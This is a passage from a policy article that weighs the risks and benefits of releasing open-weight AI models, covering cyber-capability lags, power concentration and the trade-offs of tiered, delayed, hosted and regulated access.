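Careful operators can prevent many accidents but do little to stop determined misuse, which depends on the least careful operator. Imagine that 1,000 companies host a model and 950 of them screen requests properly. Someone who picks a host at random has a 5% chance of using one that doesn't screen properly, so each careful host makes ordinary users safer. A criminal will look for one of the other 50 hosts or run a private copy.

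AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that safety has never been only the model developer's job. Banks can block suspicious payments, and laboratories that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous customers. These barriers protect people whichever model an attacker uses, so they are worth strengthening. But banks and laboratories can't check whether a clinic's model gives safe advice.

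### Whether to release dangerous models

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. If a few companies control the best models, they can set prices and decide which customers and countries to serve. Three providers already account for about 88% of American companies' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an American developer of open models.

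Open weights reduce this control but don't end it. Training a frontier model still takes enormous sums, and a company that publishes its models can stop. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. That dependency would be milder, though, because nobody can take back copies already downloaded. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, makes a similar case for activists fighting authoritarian governments, who have good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs. But many Chinese open-weight models refuse to help organise a petition in China, so an activist there may need a modified copy.

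Seger's argument doesn't require publishing every model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some highly capable models could be too risky to open, at least at first. An open model somewhat behind the frontier can still give customers an alternative and lower prices, as recent price cuts suggest.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face's own use of GLM-5.2 in July is an example. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objects that attackers adapt faster than hospitals do. The two seem to have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new tool within hours, while a hospital may need months to install an update. Closed developers could help by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model, but the developers would then decide who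 qualifies, and a company under attack can't wait long for approval.

The Next Web reports that Papadatos also thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The best argument for this is that a developer can later publish a model it wrongly withheld, but can't withdraw one it wrongly published.

AI Frontiers replies that governments should restrict access only on good evidence of harm, and that the best models as of August 2025 gave malicious users negligible advantages. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. It is still reasonable to demand evidence, but there is now much more of it on cyberattacks.

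Companies on both sides of the debate over open weights have money at stake. According to Media Monitor, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more American open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models. The two sides still agree on some facts. An industry letter that Nvidia hosts, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

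### Time to prepare

Withholding a model has little lasting effect if another company soon publishes an equally capable one, but it can still give defenders time. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing pairs that perform alike. On short tasks testing particular cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on this result because it ran fewer tests of that kind. Together,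 the two results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A lag of four to seven months from April 2026 would put open models at the level of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. By late September, though, Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks.

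A few months to prepare helps only organisations that can act in that time. A software company with access to a strong closed model may be able to search its code and repair the worst flaws. A hospital has to wait for its suppliers to release fixes, then install them without interrupting care. It may also run equipment that no longer gets updates. Such hospitals benefit more from the preparation period if governments and suppliers use it on their behalf.

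### Between open and closed

Several arrangements try to keep some benefits of open weights while limiting misuse.

| Arrangement | Who gains access | Who loses it | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Approved researchers, to models that might otherwise stay closed | People who can't get approval | Vetting and security conditions, until a copy leaks |
| Delayed release | Defenders and API customers first, then everyone | People who need the weights during the delay | The service's guardrails at first, then only what training put into the weights |
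| Hosted access with fine-tuning | People who want to adapt a closed model | People who need offline use or the model's internals | Classifiers, monitoring, and checks on the fine-tuned model |
| Duties on hosting companies | Nobody new | Anonymous customers, and customers of hosts that close | Screening and records for hosted use, but not for private copies |

Under tiered release, developers publish most models freely but restrict the most dangerous ones. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only approved researchers download these, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Large universities would get approval more easily than independent researchers or small companies, and people in poorer countries might have no recognised institution to vouch for them. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

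A single leak would also make restricted weights public. If 500 approved users each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With 20 users, it would be under 10%. Restricted downloads therefore suit small groups, and larger groups would be safer working in a sandbox, where researchers use the model without receiving the weights.

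China may adopt tiers of its own. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect basic models to remain free, frontier models to face a security review and the most sensitive ones to stay in China. Foreigners would lose access to that last group, no matter how careful they were. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risks but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

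Delayed release restricts fewer people, and only for a while. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which was long enough for some tests but not for most hospitals to strengthen their systems. A six-month delay on top of AISI's four to seven months would give defenders 10 to 13 months, if no rival published a similar model sooner. The developer could sell access in the meantime, so a delay should cost it less than never publishing the weights.

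Hosted fine-tuning would suit a company that wants to teach a model its own style or terminology. The developer keeps the weights and can screen the training data, test the result and close accounts. But researchers have used such services to break safeguards, so developers have to check each fine-tuned model as carefully as the original. The hospital would still have to send its records to someone else, and most of the research in the CSET study would remain impossible.

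Governments could also require companies that host open-weight models to screen requests, keep records and act on signs of misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosts look like a promising chokepoint for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which few people can run without a data centre. Rules for hosts would do almost nothing about a model that fits on a laptop. Criminals could also still rent bare processors and install K3 themselves, unless the rules covered the companies renting them out.

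Such duties would raise prices and could push small hosts out of business. Legitimate users, including security teams that chose an open model to avoid false alarms, would also face more of them. But a hospital that rented an open model would get screening included in the price, as it does with Claude. A few dozen hosts would do the screening that thousands of small operators now do separately or not at all.
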